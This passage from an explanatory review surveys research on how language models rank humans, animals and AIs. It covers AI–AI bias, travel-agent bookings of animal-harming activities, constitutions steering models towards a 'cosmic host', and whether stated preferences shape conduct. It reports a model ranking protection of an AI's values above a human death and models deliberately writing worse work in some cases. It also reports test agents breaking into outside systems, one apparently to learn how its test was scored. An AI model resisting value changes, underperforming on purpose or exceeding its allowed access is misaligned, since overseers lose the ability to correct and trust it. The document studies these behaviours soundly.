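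Rankings of human lives, animals and the model's own survival were among the least stable. In six of the seven regions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none under the other three conditions, so an evaluator who tested only with news articles would have missed this ranking.

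The researchers can't tell whether the tasks changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted to read. Either way, a single number for how much a model values a human is misleading. Asking without any task isn't neutral, since the models then answered in the style of a formal essay and often gave unusual rankings. The researchers tested only five models, in English.

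*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models' choices go round in circles in ways that no single ranking can explain. This doesn't mean that the model is confused. Suppose it answers from one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

- child, dog, AI
- dog, AI, child
- AI, child, dog

Each of the three rankings is consistent, but together they form a cycle, because the child beats the dog in two of them, the dog beats the AI in two, and the AI beats the child in two. The paper compares a language model to a parliament, and statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than a model with one. The broad order can still be stable, because the members of a parliament may all agree that nuclear war is bad and still disagree about whether to save a dog or an AI.

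### Whether models favour their own kind

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour text by other language models. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had models write their own version of each. They asked a model to recommend one item from each pair without telling it who had written which, and ran each comparison in both orders. Because the models' versions might have been better, they also asked 13 research assistants to choose, with six judging each kind of text.

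| Description | Model that wrote it | Humans choosing the model's version | Models choosing the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The sample was only six people per category, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the human texts were real product listings, abstracts and Wikipedia summaries. It adds that sellers often hire professionals to write listings, so the models weren't rejecting careless amateur writing.

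The simplest explanation for this preference is that models trained in similar ways like the same kind of prose, much as an editor may prefer the style taught at their old school without caring about its former pupils. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis that compares which model wrote each text with which model chose it, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. It would therefore be a mistake to read the preference as the loyalty to one's own kind that Williams described in humans.

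The effect on people could still be bad. Laurito and colleagues describe a future in which sellers and job applicants have to pay for an AI to write for them because an AI will judge the result. They also describe a more speculative one in which AI agents mostly trade with each other and gradually push humans out of the economy. Neither outcome would require any AI to dislike humans or to know which texts humans had written.

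### How models rank humans and animals

Choices between humans and animals can help show what a model has learned to value from human writing. A model that values humans as such should save a human over an equally clever animal, while one that values cleverness should be indifferent.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave seven models questions that psychologists had earlier asked people. In one set, which Wilks and colleagues had given to adults and children, two boats are sinking and the model can save only one. The models nearly always saved one human over dogs or pigs, even 100 of them. They preferred humans more strongly than American adults did, and far more strongly than children did.

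Another set concerned a human and a chimpanzee with the same fatal illness and only one dose of medicine. Here the researchers stated how mentally capable each patient was. The 296 people in the earlier study favoured the human every time. When the two patients were equally capable, none of the seven models had a preference. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models chose the chimpanzee and two had no preference.

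The researchers tentatively suggest that models give weight to mental capacity rather than species, and save humans from sinking boats because they assume humans have more of it. If so, a model that applied this standard consistently would save a superintelligence before any human.

But the models may have given weight to capacity only because the questions emphasised it. The questions were also probably in their training data. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether a model would give the same weight to an obviously irrelevant feature if the question emphasised it.

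The same study used 1,003 statements that treat animals as things for human use, such as a remark about how soft a pigskin jacket is. On average, 17 models recognised 86% of them as speciesist but judged only 34% to be wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat, as Western societies do. Asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, four models usually did so for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. This distinction follows the customs of the people whose writing the models learned from, not a principle about intelligence or suffering.

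These studies only asked models questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) had ten models act as travel agents with tools for searching and booking. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. The customer never mentioned animals. The researchers varied prices, ratings and list order across 13 such scenarios, producing 156 bookings or refusals for each model.

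An agent that picked at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did worse. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did so only 19% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so the results show that the models did what the customer asked without giving the animals enough weight to change the booking, not that they preferred cruelty.

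When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently take animals into account, but mostly didn't until somebody mentioned them. They also did better on activities whose cruelty gets more publicity, avoiding bookings to swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time.

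Today's AI agents usually work for humans, so the creatures whose interests a customer's request leaves out are often animals. If AIs one day work mostly for other AIs, those requests could leave out human interests too.

### Steering models towards the cosmic host

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a research project whose results appeared in 2026, tested whether a written document can change which side a model takes. It started from Bostrom's argument that an AI should respect the norms of whatever beings dominate the cosmos.

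The documents were *constitutions*, written statements of the values that a model should follow. The project began with 37 clauses modelled on a constitution that the company Anthropic published. Six imaginary delegates then proposed amendments. Five represented schools of human ethics, such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and one represented the cosmic host. A model combined their amendments into one constitution, giving the idea of a host either 10% or 90% credence.

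Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each one, the model under test chose an answer that put human welfare first, put reducing suffering first, or followed the host's presumed wishes. Most tests ran three times, so a model usually gave 90 answers under each condition.

Without a constitution, models from the same developer tended to make similar choices. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards human welfare, though Claude Opus 4.6 leaned that way much less than its predecessor. It chose human welfare 53% of the time, reducing suffering 40% and the host 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 18% of the time, more often than the Claude Opus or GPT models, but ranked it last in 66% of cases.

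The constitution with 90% credence raised Gemini 3 Pro's choice of the host from 18% to 35%. The one with 10% credence lowered it by 15 points. Claude and GPT models moved much less towards the host, and GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from it. The same document also affected three Claude models in different ways, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
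|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

After reading about the host, Opus 4.5 focused less on humans, but it mostly switched to reducing suffering. In one scenario, keeping a cosmic machine running meant intense suffering for trillions of simulated beings. The constitution led several models to side against the host in that scenario, because it also gave top priority to preventing severe suffering.

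Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare but kept the advice to choose as though setting a policy for many similar agents. It moved Gemini 3 Pro 25 points towards the host, more than the version with many references to aliens did. So Gemini may have been following the argument rather than reacting to words like "cosmic". But this constitution also left out the priority on preventing suffering, which could explain some of the difference.

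The project checked this with 81 questions about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether your choice is evidence of what someone has already predicted you will do. Bostrom's distant civilisations would need similar reasoning to cooperate without meeting. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards treating choices as evidence, compared with 12 for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. OLMo 3.1, a smaller open model, moved towards the host in the scenarios but away from this reasoning in the Newcomb questions, so it may not have understood why the constitution favoured the host.

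Two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 also debated the idea, and the one instructed to be more sympathetic to the host gave up its position after about 24 turns. In a panel with Claude and GPT models, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the credence in the 10% constitution was 90%, even after the others quoted the text. The project's later attempts to reproduce this failed.

These tests are small and exploratory. If a model tends to answer a scenario the same way each time, three runs of 30 scenarios give little more information than one run. Gemini's move from 18% to 35% would then be a change in about five scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro, moved by only 12 points under the 90% constitution and started out closer to the Claude and GPT models. Models also wrote the scenarios and the constitutions, so the tests may partly measure how one model responds to science fiction written by another.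 Putting a document in a prompt also influences a model much less than training on it would.

The tests are still relevant to the hope that developers can build concern for humans into AI. Claude's human-centred default probably results from how Anthropic trained it, though the tests can't confirm this. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models on similar kinds of human writing but got different defaults, so the writing alone doesn't determine how a model ranks humans.

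### From answers to conduct

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models make some effort to bring about the outcomes they prefer in a questionnaire, as we expect people to do.

They first worked out seven models' preferences over religions, animal species, nationalities and political policies, in much the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The resulting rankings were about 94% accurate at predicting choices that the researchers had held back. Next, they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each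 was written for.

The judges picked the entry written for the model's preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If the rankings had motivated the models, that figure should have been higher. The models were able to write better, since the judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the researchers urged the models to try hard. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped.

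But the models did write worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only about 40% of comparisons against entries with no outcome attached. So the quality of models' work can depend on consequences that their developers have probably trained them to avoid. The finer rankings, such as which nationality to save, had no detectable effect on their writing.

This weakens the alarming reading of GPT-4o's exchange rates, since a model may rank itself above an American in a questionnaire without acting on that ranking. It also weakens the reassuring results, since a model that always saves the human from the sinking boat has shown only that it knows which answer to give, or that it prefers that answer when giving it requires no sacrifice. The study covers writing quality, though, and a preference that doesn't improve an essay might still affect a direct decision, such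 as whom to treat first.

A model can also cause harm by pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with how it ranks people. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems while pursuing goals that developers had set them in tests. METR, which investigated one of the attacks, said that attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. That motive involves no hostility to humans, and questions about sinking boats would not have revealed it.

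Tests of today's models are even weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had preferences more similar to one another's, which they attributed to overlapping training data. If that is right, the similarity might disappear in a system that learned mostly by other means. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's capability and how readily it condemned the mistreatment of animals, so their results give no clear trend to extend to more capable systems.

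A superintelligence would also have choices that no current model has. A current model's answer that it would put a human's survival before its own requires no sacrifice. Even if the answer is sincere, we would learn more by watching what a system does when it has to make that choice.
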